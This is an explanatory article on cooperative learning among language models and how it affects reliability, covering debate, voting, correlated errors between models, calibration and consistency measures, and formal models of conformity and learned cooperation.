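# Cooperative learning among language models and its effect on their reliability

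## What cooperative learning means and how reliability differs from accuracy

Cooperative learning means training two or more language models, or one model in several roles, together on a task so that each learns from what the others do. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers usually train each model alone. In cooperative learning, each model's reward or training data depends on what the others produce, and a model benefits when its partner does well.

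*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that made the final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by running code or searching the web. The paper adds that communication overhead, duplicated work and poor coordination can cancel out the benefit of using a group. One proposed remedy is to train the group together.

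Studies of such training mostly report correct answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. People who rely on a model also need to know whether it makes things up, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it behaves consistently over time. A model's benchmark score can rise without improvement in any of these.

### How the training works

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A majority vote uses this variation by sampling several answers independently and keeping the most common one. When all the samples come from one model, researchers call the vote self-consistency.

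Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model samples several attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method described in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026). For mathematics and code, they often come from a verifier, a program or trained model that scores whether an answer is correct. A program that compares the answer with a known solution makes few mistakes. A trained verifier only estimates correctness, as in Park, Han and colleagues (2025), *MAPoRL2*, where it gives the probability that the final answer is correct. Models trained on such estimates learn whatever the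 verifier rewards, including answers it mistakenly scores highly.

Joint training means updating the weights of several cooperating models or roles in the same run. One agent might plan, another solve and a third check, with a single reward for the finished text. That reward doesn't show which agent made the final answer right, a problem known as credit assignment. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, point out that a wrong intermediate answer therefore earns the full reward whenever the group recovers from it. Training methods differ in how they assign credit. Zarov and colleagues give every token in the group the same credit. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a team reward with a separate one for each role. Park and colleagues base the reward for an answer partly on the whole group's later answers, so a model earns reward for a useful hint even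 if it was wrong at the time.

The members of a group can all be the same model. Zeng and colleagues compare a shared policy, in which every role uses the same weights, with isolated policies, in which each type of role has its own weights. ("Policy" is the usual word for a model being trained with reinforcement learning.) In Avalon-M1, a chief executive and up to eight specialists all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. The choice probably matters for reliability, because a reviewer with the same weights as the writer may well have the same blind spots, and a group cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. Researchers call errors correlated when models tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.

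### Practices with similar names

Much of what people call multi-agent collaboration involves no joint training. A developer takes finished models, assigns them roles in the prompt (the text a model reads before it answers) and lets them exchange messages. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "learning to cooperate", where agents train together under a shared task reward. It observes that models are initially trained in isolation, and that groups relying on prompts alone often repeat themselves or get worse over additional rounds. A group without joint training is still a useful comparison. If it does as well as a jointly trained group, the improvement comes from the messages rather than the joint training.

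One-way teaching is also called collaboration. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large, finished model, which doesn't change. *Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "collaborative learning" in its subtitle for a method even further from joint training. Its teacher models hold private examples of a task and write instructions or artificial examples for a student model, which adds that text to its prompt. No model's weights change. The student solved 63.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with sixteen artificial examples and 63.6% with sixteen real ones. Some of the artificial examples contained wrong solutions but did no harm, so the team suspected that the student took mainly the format from its teachers and relied on its own ability for the mathematics.

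A large literature also studies whether agents cooperate when their interests conflict, for example when several of them draw on a common resource and each would profit from taking more than its share. Cooperative learning is designed so that partners have no such conflict. Success at one does not always carry over to the other. After training on a single collective reward, Zarov and colleagues tested collective action separately and found that cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with incentives and enforcement.

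### Where the idea comes from

The oldest clear ancestor of cooperative learning among language models is co-training, which Blum and Mitchell described in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), two decades before present-day language models. They trained two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses, starting from only twelve labelled pages. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used the words in the links that pointed to it. Each then labelled the four new pages it could classify most confidently, those pages joined the shared training set, and both classifiers trained again. After thirty rounds, the error of the two classifiers combined was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when they were trained on the twelve pages alone. The link classifier improved much less on its own, with its error falling from 12.4% to 11.6%.

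Blum and Mitchell also proved that the method can work from a weak start if, once the true class of a page is known, the words on the page carry no further information about the words in the links. Under that condition, one classifier's mistakes act as random noise for the other, and a learner can average noise away. Mistakes that both classifiers share would instead get stronger with every round. Blum and Mitchell doubted their own condition, remarking that the theorem shows why it is "not really so plausible after all". The condition is even harder to meet for language models that learned from much the same text.

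Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, brought the idea to neural networks that recognise images. Where distillation has a fixed teacher, their networks start untrained and teach one another throughout. For two networks, the quantity that the first one minimises is

L₁ = C₁ + D(p₂ ‖ p₁)

Here C₁ is the ordinary penalty for missing the true label, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first network's probabilities p₁ are from its partner's probabilities p₂. The partner uses the same formula with the subscripts swapped. On a standard image classification test with 100 categories, a small network reached 68.99% accuracy alone, 69.48% when it imitated an already trained network about seventy times its size, and 70.73% when the two trained together.

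Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that such networks could reinforce each other's errors, which they call groupthink. They argue that the true labels guard against this, because training still penalizes each network for its own wrong answers. This safeguard depends on the supply of true labels, and some later training methods for language models do without them. The networks also grow more alike as they imitate one another, so their errors may overlap more than before.

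The shared reward comes from cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents act in one environment and earn a team score. Two findings from that field recur in research on language models. The first is that sharing weights among agents makes learning more efficient but can make it harder for them to take on distinct roles, as Zeng and colleagues note. The second is that agents trained on the team score alone have performed as well as agents trained with elaborate schemes for dividing the credit, which Zarov and colleagues cite in defence of their own simple method.

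Most later studies build on a procedure that involves no training, introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of the model behind ChatGPT at the time answered the same question separately. Each copy then received the others' answers and was asked to update its own, and this step could be repeated for further rounds. The name "debate" is a little misleading, because no copy argues for an assigned side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed a debate with assigned sides in 2018, with a human judge to decide it.

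Debate among three copies of a model over two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school mathematics, the figures were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%. Each test had only a hundred problems, and the reported margins of error were three to four points, so debate's lead over the vote in school mathematics could be due to chance. Debate also requires models to read and write more text than a vote over one round of answers, and later studies have examined how much of its lead remains when both methods use the same amount of computation.

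Du and colleagues also found that factual accuracy rose from 66.0% to 73.8% on short biographies of computer scientists, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They left out the majority vote for these tasks because free-text answers are hard to count, although counting would have been easy on MMLU. The biography score only checks whether a text agrees with a list of known facts, so it misses invented details that the list does not cover.

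When the researchers in the same experiments asked single copies how sure they were, the copies reported high confidence even on facts where they contradicted one another. Debates usually ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer, which the models then affirmed confidently, citing the others' agreement.

### The parts of reliability

Reliability, in the broad sense used here, is how far people can depend on a system. A reliable system makes few false claims, expresses its confidence honestly, gives the same result on repeated runs, and behaves safely on unusual or hostile input. Engineers have a stricter definition: the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why this stricter definition does not yet fit AI agents. There is no agreement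 on whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the tasks and tools an agent will meet. They therefore turned concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields into twelve measures under four headings.

| Part | Question | How Rabanser and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when the task is the same? | Repeat each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions, their order and the cost |
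| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Divide accuracy under tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Can the agent tell when it is likely to fail? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare this with the outcome |
| Safety | How serious are the failures? | Count the tasks that break a rule and weight the worst breach in each by its severity |

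Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The Brier score combines the two. It is the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

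Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on general assistant tasks and airline customer-service tasks. Over those two years accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Calibration improved noticeably and rule-breaking became rarer in recent models. Consistency stayed low, and small models often matched or beat large ones on it. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on the assistant tasks. The evidence is limited because the study used only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, and relied on a language model to judge safety. Still, the results show that the parts of reliability don't always improve together, so a single overall score can mislead. The researchers leave safety out of their own average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still do catastrophic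 harm in the remaining 1%.

People expect a reliable language model to avoid false claims and resist deliberate attacks, but this framework does not count false claims as such, and Rabanser and colleagues also leave out attacks. A hallucination is a claim that is false, or that neither the given source nor established knowledge supports, and researchers usually measure the share of such claims in a text. They should also report how much the model said or answered, because a model can avoid nearly all false claims by saying almost nothing. Tests of hostile input typically count how often a model carries out a harmful request, or how often a planted instruction diverts it from its task.

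### The same accuracy, different reliability

Two systems that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly have the same accuracy, but one may give its user more help in finding the errors. If the first system flags 16 of its 20 errors as doubtful and no correct answers, a user who sends the flagged answers to a person for checking is left with 84 answers, of which 80, or about 95%, are right. If the second system flags nothing, its user has 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and no indication of which to check.

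The example also shows why calibration alone is a weak test. If the second system assigns 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help find the errors. Its Brier score is 0.84. If the first system assigns 95% confidence to the answers it does not flag and 5% to those it does, it scores about 0.96. A system that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would score 0.80.

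Repeated runs can also distinguish systems that have the same accuracy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the source of the customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k runs at a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs has a pass^5 of 33% (0.8⁵) if its failures are independent and equally likely on every task, but 80% if it always fails on the same fifth of the tasks.

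| How the failures fall | One run | All five runs | At least one of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with 80% success on every question | 80% | 33% | nearly 100% | 0.36 |
| On half the questions only, with 60% success there | 80% | 54% | 99% | 0.52 |
| Always on the same fifth of the questions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

The last column shows the score Rabanser and colleagues use for outcomes. For a question with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², averaged over questions, so a question answered correctly half the time scores 0 and one answered always correctly or always incorrectly scores 1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule behind the table, which is that raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if the runs are independent. When runs share a cause of success or failure, such as the difficulty of the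 question, pass^k is equal to or higher than that estimate, and a large gap is a sign that the runs were not independent.

Real agents fail partly at random and partly on the same tasks each time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If its failures had been random, it would have completed about 2% on all eight. Most of its failures therefore clustered on particular tasks, but enough varied between runs that its success rate fell by more than half when it had to complete a task every time.

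Consistent failure is useful because an operator can identify the tasks an agent always gets wrong and give them to someone else. But a high consistency score does not guarantee quality, since an agent that repeats the same false statement on every run gets a perfect score. This matters especially for groups, whose members may agree because the answer is true or because one copied another.

### What counts as a gain in reliability

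*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, treats success on a single run as a measure of capability and success on every run as a measure of reliability. The two are hard to separate in practice because many reliability scores rise whenever accuracy does. If an agent with random failures improves from 80% to 90% per run, its chance of five successes in a row goes from 33% to 59%, and its outcome consistency goes from 0.36 to 0.64. Its Brier score also improves, even if it still states the same confidence on every task, matching its overall success rate. All three scores can improve without the agent getting any better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

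More computation can have the same effect. If the agent that is right 80% of the time and fails at random answers each question five times, a majority vote is right 94% of the time, even if all its wrong answers agree with one another. The chance of getting five questions in a row right rises from 33% to 74%, with five times the computation and no training. If the failures always fall on the same questions, voting doesn't help.

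So evidence for cooperative learning has to show a gain in at least one part of reliability beyond what higher accuracy or more computation would explain. A convincing study compares systems at similar accuracy, or estimates how much of the gain accuracy alone would produce, and gives the single model as much computation as the group. It also needs a model that received the same kind of training alone. Zeng and colleagues include such a model and also place it in every role of the untrained group, which separates the effect of learning together from the effect of having learned at all.

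## Formal arguments about when models can correct one another

A group of language models is more reliable than its members only if right answers tend to win out over wrong ones in a vote, in discussion or during training. Researchers have built mathematical models of all three processes. These are far simpler than real language models, but they show what a group needs before its members can correct one another, and some of the quantities in them can be measured.

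### Voting and shared mistakes

The oldest argument is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, suppose three models err independently and each answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%.

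If the three models fail on exactly the same questions, the vote's accuracy stays at 80%. The vote can be less accurate than the individual models if, whenever one model is wrong, exactly one of the other two is wrong as well. The errors then fall on 30% of the questions, and the vote is wrong on all of these, so its accuracy drops to 70%.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a group in which a factor common to all members, such as how misleading a question is, partly determines who gets it wrong. The strength of that factor is ρ, which runs from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). As the group grows without limit, the error rate of the vote falls only to

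Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this floor is 11.7%. An unlimited number of such models would be right 88.3% of the time, slightly less often than three independent ones.

Current models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong options at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different architectures.

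Models that answer wrongly can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and often attributes this to an attractive distractor. Shared errors weaken a vote almost regardless of their cause. On that test, a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions.

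Comparing overlap between strong and weak models requires a correction, since two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA for this purpose:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 for the right answer, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for the same wrong one). If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option as well as their final choices.

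Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and free-text answers leave more room for models to differ.

Another way to express overlap is the number of independent votes a panel is worth. For k models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, it is

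k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The shortfall may be partly due to the test, which took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

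The same formula gives an even smaller number for rough numerical estimates by small models. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), thirty draws from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty draws from one model are typically worth only 1.1 to 1.3, so mixing models helps a little.

Averages over pairs of models can still hide the most serious failures, which occur when every model is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, must fail in these cases. Pairwise correlations do not determine how often they occur. Three models that are each right 80% of the time can have errors with no pairwise correlation and all be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 4% of questions.

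Chen measured this rate directly for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%. Voting among these models can therefore reach an accuracy of at most about 95%. A group could exceed that limit by working out an answer none of its members had given, which is one reason to let models talk rather than only vote.

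A common remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. They study two models checking the same claims, and derive how often both accept the same false one:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. That figure rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more than lowering the correlation to 0.26, because it would reduce the figure to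 6.8%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models across families reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Choosing models for how differently they behave may work somewhat better than choosing them by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote on all ten benchmarks, but the gain was often small. On one set of hard exam questions, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per hundred instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per hundred, came on a test where the diverse groups also gave fewer right answers and left more questions unanswered. This still helps reliability, since an unanswered question does not mislead anyone,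 but the models did not correct one another.

Overlap also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had initially been less like its teacher's, and this relationship weakened but remained after they adjusted for differences in accuracy. The teaching went only one way, so the result only suggests what might happen when models train together. If joint training makes partners more alike, as it did with the image networks that taught one another, they could have less to learn from each other as training continues.

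### The information limit

The voting argument takes each model's answer as fixed. Once models read one another's messages, it matters whether the messages contain anything new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a precise condition. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that every agent receives, and X₁ to X_K any further evidence that individual agents hold. Suppose the individual evidence is redundant, meaning that

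I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then the transcript of the discussion, however long, also contains no information about Y beyond what is already in S. The proof is short. Agents produce every message from the evidence plus random choices that have nothing to do with the answer, and processing evidence cannot create new information about Y. An ideal reasoner who had S could ignore the whole discussion.

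However, language models are not ideal reasoners. A model asked for the prime factors of 8,633 already has all the information it needs. A message proposing 89 × 97 adds no information in the formal sense, but it saves the model a search and is easy to check. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same distinction between information and computation, and stresses that the result does not predict whether debate or voting will do better on a given budget.

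That leaves the question of what else the computation could have bought. In the simplest form of debate, where each agent reads only the other agents' latest messages, K agents talking for T rounds use about as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Three agents debating for two rounds with r = ½ could instead have produced nine separate answers for a vote. If everyone started with the same prompt, the debate has to make better use of that computation than the vote does.

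Communication helps much more when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Knowing only one or two of the bits doesn't help answer it. Each agent alone is right half the time, and so is a vote over their guesses. If the agents share their bits, they are right every time. The condition refers to all the evidence jointly because considering each agent's evidence separately would miss this gain.

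Private evidence makes a gain possible but does not guarantee it, because agents still have to disclose what matters and interpret it correctly. "The same evidence" is also less clearly defined than it appears in the formula. Two copies of one model with the same prompt have the same evidence, but two models trained on different texts may remember different facts, which could count as private evidence. The result also assumes that agents receive no outside information, but an agent that can run a program or look something up gets new evidence from the outcome.

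### The conformity threshold

Discussion can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two numbers: a, the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round of discussion, and b, the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

p + (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose a = 0.30 and b = 0.10. In a group that is 60% right, corrections add 12 percentage points and new mistakes remove 6, so accuracy rises to 66%. In a group that is 90% right, corrections add only 3 points and new mistakes remove 9, so accuracy falls to 84%. Gains and losses balance at the conformity threshold:

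p* = a / (a + b) = 0.75

Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%. The first rises from 66% to 69.6% and then 71.8%, while the second falls from 84% to 80.4% and then 78.2%.

In this example, a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one, yet discussion still harms the stronger group because it has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. In a group that is 95% right, wrong agents must be at least 19 times as likely to change their answers as right ones to keep accuracy from falling. A debate procedure that helped weak models could therefore make their stronger successors less accurate.

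A verifier can raise the threshold. Suppose it approves 90% of changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 20% of changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Then a falls to 0.27 and b to 0.02, which puts the threshold at about 93%, and the group that started at 90% accuracy now improves to 90.9%. A fair comparison with a single model must give that model the same verifier.

Training might also change a and b. Park and colleagues included optional bonuses in their reward for this purpose. These reward an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one and penalize it for the reverse, with separate weights for when the majority was right and when it was wrong. The first pair of weights encourages agents to accept good advice, and the second encourages them to resist a mistaken majority. Both matter for the threshold, because a model that learned only to follow the majority would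 abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones whenever it was outnumbered.

The two rates can make agents seem to influence one another even when they don't. Suppose an agent ignores its peers and answers afresh each round, with a 60% chance of being right. It will turn 60% of its wrong answers into right ones and 40% of its right answers into wrong ones. In a transcript, this looks like a discussion with a threshold of 60%. To measure the effect of discussion, researchers need a control run in which agents answer again without reading one another's answers.

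The model also assumes that a and b stay constant no matter how many peers are right. In practice, an agent that sees four correct answers is probably more likely to switch to the right one than an agent that sees four wrong answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models discussion so that its effect depends on the answers peers give. Each agent starts with a count for each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its count. After every round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each time it saw that answer, including its own. Suppose three agents each start with a count of three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which gives each a 60% chance of being right. On average, they will see 1.8 right answers among the three. Each agent's expected chance of being right in the next round is then (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3), which is still 60%.

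Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in general when an agent's chance of being right equals the average for the agents it observes. That chance may rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value does not change, which makes it a martingale. In the example, it rises to 75% for an agent that sees three right answers and falls to 37.5% for one that sees three wrong answers.

One round of discussion can make the vote slightly less accurate even though the individual agents do not get worse. Before the discussion, a majority of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time. Afterwards, all three have seen the same answers and share the same counts, so their errors are more correlated and their majority is right 64.2% of the time.

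When agents differ in ability, the weaker ones can gain at the expense of the stronger ones. Suppose one agent starts with counts of four to one in favor of the right answer (an 80% chance of being right), another starts with two to three (40%), and each sees both answers. After one round, their expected chances of being right are 74.3% and 45.7%. The average is still 60%, but a user who had relied on the stronger agent would have been better off without the discussion.

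The two models of discussion give different results because they rest on different assumptions about influence. The first assumes constant rates, so accuracy drifts toward the threshold. In the second, by Choi and colleagues, right and wrong answers carry equal weight, so accuracy does not drift. Their tests on seven benchmarks broadly fit this second model, with individual accuracy roughly flat from round to round.

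However, neither model includes the contents of arguments, which are how debate is supposed to help. If a reader can recognise a valid proof, a right answer carries more weight than a wrong one and the balance no longer holds. Choi and colleagues locked in any correct answer, which amounts to setting b to zero. That requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it only shows how much there is to gain. They also tested two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both improved on ordinary debate, but they depend on the majority being right more often than a single agent.

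### Confidence as a message

So far, an agent's message has been just an answer. It can also say how likely the answer is to be right, and Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much difference that can make. In their example, Alice and Bob must choose between action 1 and action 0. Three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that action 1 is right is

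0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Shi and colleagues call this a chained-parity task because each term multiplies the previous product by one more bit. Neither agent can work out the probability alone. The table shows the case where b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, first when the agents exchange probabilities and then when they exchange only the action they currently prefer.

| Round | Speaker | Newly used bit | Probability message | Action message |
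|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | b₁ = +1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | b₂ = −1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | b₃ = +1 | 0.45 | 1 (b₂ still unknown) |

When Alice sends 0.70, Bob can infer that b₁ is +1. Because his own bit is −1, he subtracts 0.15 and sends 0.55. Alice would have received 0.85 if Bob's bit had been +1, so she can infer that it is −1. She subtracts another 0.10 and arrives at 0.45, which makes action 0 the better choice.

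With action messages, Alice sends 1 and Bob also sends 1. He would have sent 1 whatever his bit was, since both 0.55 and 0.85 favour action 1. Alice therefore learns nothing from him and sticks with action 1. Every later message will repeat Alice's first bit.

Shi and colleagues prove both results for chains of any length, provided that the first term outweighs the second and that different sequences of bits always produce different probabilities. Exchanging probabilities pools all the evidence. But with the three weights used here, exchanging actions leads to a decision that the full evidence does not support whenever b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, which happens a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a five-round version, and the networks behaved much as the theory predicts.

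In this example, agents who exchange actions make the wrong decision, given the full evidence, a quarter of the time. This lowers their accuracy only slightly, because in those cases the evidence favours the better action by just 55% to 45%. Over all cases, they choose the action that turns out to be right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for agents who exchange probabilities. Alice would also achieve 70% alone, using just her first bit. For reliability, the difference in stated confidence may matter more. In the case shown, Alice would put the chance that action 1 is right at 70% if she had only action messages, but given the combined evidence, it is 45%.

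The advantage depends on the numbers being trustworthy. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker whose reports are too strong or too weak, and who also leans toward what the previous speaker said:

report = 0.5 + c(own − 0.5) + λ(previous − 0.5)

Suppose Bob halves the strength of his own view (c = 0.5) and adds all of Alice's (λ = 1), so his 0.55 becomes 0.725. If Alice assumes that he reports accurately, she will take this to mean 0.85, the closest number he could have sent, and get his bit wrong. She then puts the probability that action 1 is right at 0.95, when it is really 0.45. Agents exchanging only actions would also have chosen action 1, but with less confidence.

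Alice can correct this distortion if she has a record of past conversations and their outcomes. From it she can learn, for example, that when she has sent 0.70 and Bob has replied 0.725, action 1 is right 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the original probability whenever different true values lead to different reports. It can't do so if Bob merely repeats what Alice said. The correction also needs known outcomes, which may be missing in the open-ended tasks where people most want help.

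This exchange needs a stronger condition than ordinary calibration, since Bob would be perfectly calibrated if he always reported 50%. The proof uses conversation calibration, which requires a report to remain accurate given the previous speaker's report. Bob's constant 50% fails this condition because action 1 is right 70% of the time after Alice has sent 0.70.

The example also assumes that both agents know the weights and do the arithmetic perfectly. Real models can avoid the problem more simply by writing out what they have seen, so the result matters most when the evidence is too long to pass on in full. Shi and colleagues tested language models on a maze where each saw only part of the map, and found that the probabilities models state in words often need correcting before they help.

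### Learning to cooperate

All of these arguments take the agents' behaviour as given. Park and colleagues ask whether training would lead an agent to cooperate. In their game, an agent can act independently by giving the conventional answer most likely to be right immediately, or cooperate by offering a partial or exploratory idea. Cooperating brings a lower reward at first but can lead to a better joint solution later.

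Consider two turns with a reward of 0.6 for acting independently, 0.4 for cooperating, and 1 for each agent in the second turn if both cooperated in the first. (The paper sets the number of cooperative acts needed at one, but its formula fits a game in which both agents must cooperate first.) Suppose the partner is fixed and cooperates with probability π. An agent that acts independently earns 0.6 twice, or 1.2. An agent that cooperates earns 0.4, followed by 1 if the partner also cooperated and 0.6 if not:

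0.4 + π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0.6 = 1 + 0.4π

Cooperating is the better choice only if π, the probability that the partner cooperates, is at least 0.5. If the partner cooperates 30% of the time, the agent earns 1.12 by cooperating and 1.2 by acting independently. Reinforcement learning would then teach the agent not to cooperate, even though each would earn 1.4 if both cooperated. The training algorithm has worked properly, because not cooperating is the agent's best response to this partner.

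When both agents are trained, the partner can change too. Park and colleagues show that two jointly trained agents will cooperate if the joint reward exceeds 0.8, which it does here. But this condition only ensures that neither agent has a reason to leave a cooperative arrangement once they have one. Mutual independence is also stable, because an agent that cooperates alone earns 1 instead of 1.2. If both agents start out cooperating 40% of the time, each has a reason to cooperate less, and simple reward-seeking will lead them to independence, whereas if both start at 60%, it will lead them to cooperation.

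Designers can make the good outcome easier to reach by changing the rewards. Raising the joint reward from 1 to 1.4 lowers the threshold for the partner's rate of cooperation from a half to a quarter. Giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards has the same effect here, because each agent then also counts its partner's gains. Neither change removes the threshold, so a shared reward alone does not guarantee that agents learn to cooperate.

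Park and colleagues also analysed games of ten and twenty turns. An agent that optimised its behaviour against a fixed partner tended to avoid cooperating, even when the partner cooperated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time. One likely reason is that in a long game, such a partner may cooperate enough by itself, so the other agent can collect the higher independent reward. Two agents that optimised together cooperated far more. These results come from solving the game mathematically rather than from training language models, so they support the logic of joint training but do not show that it works in practice.

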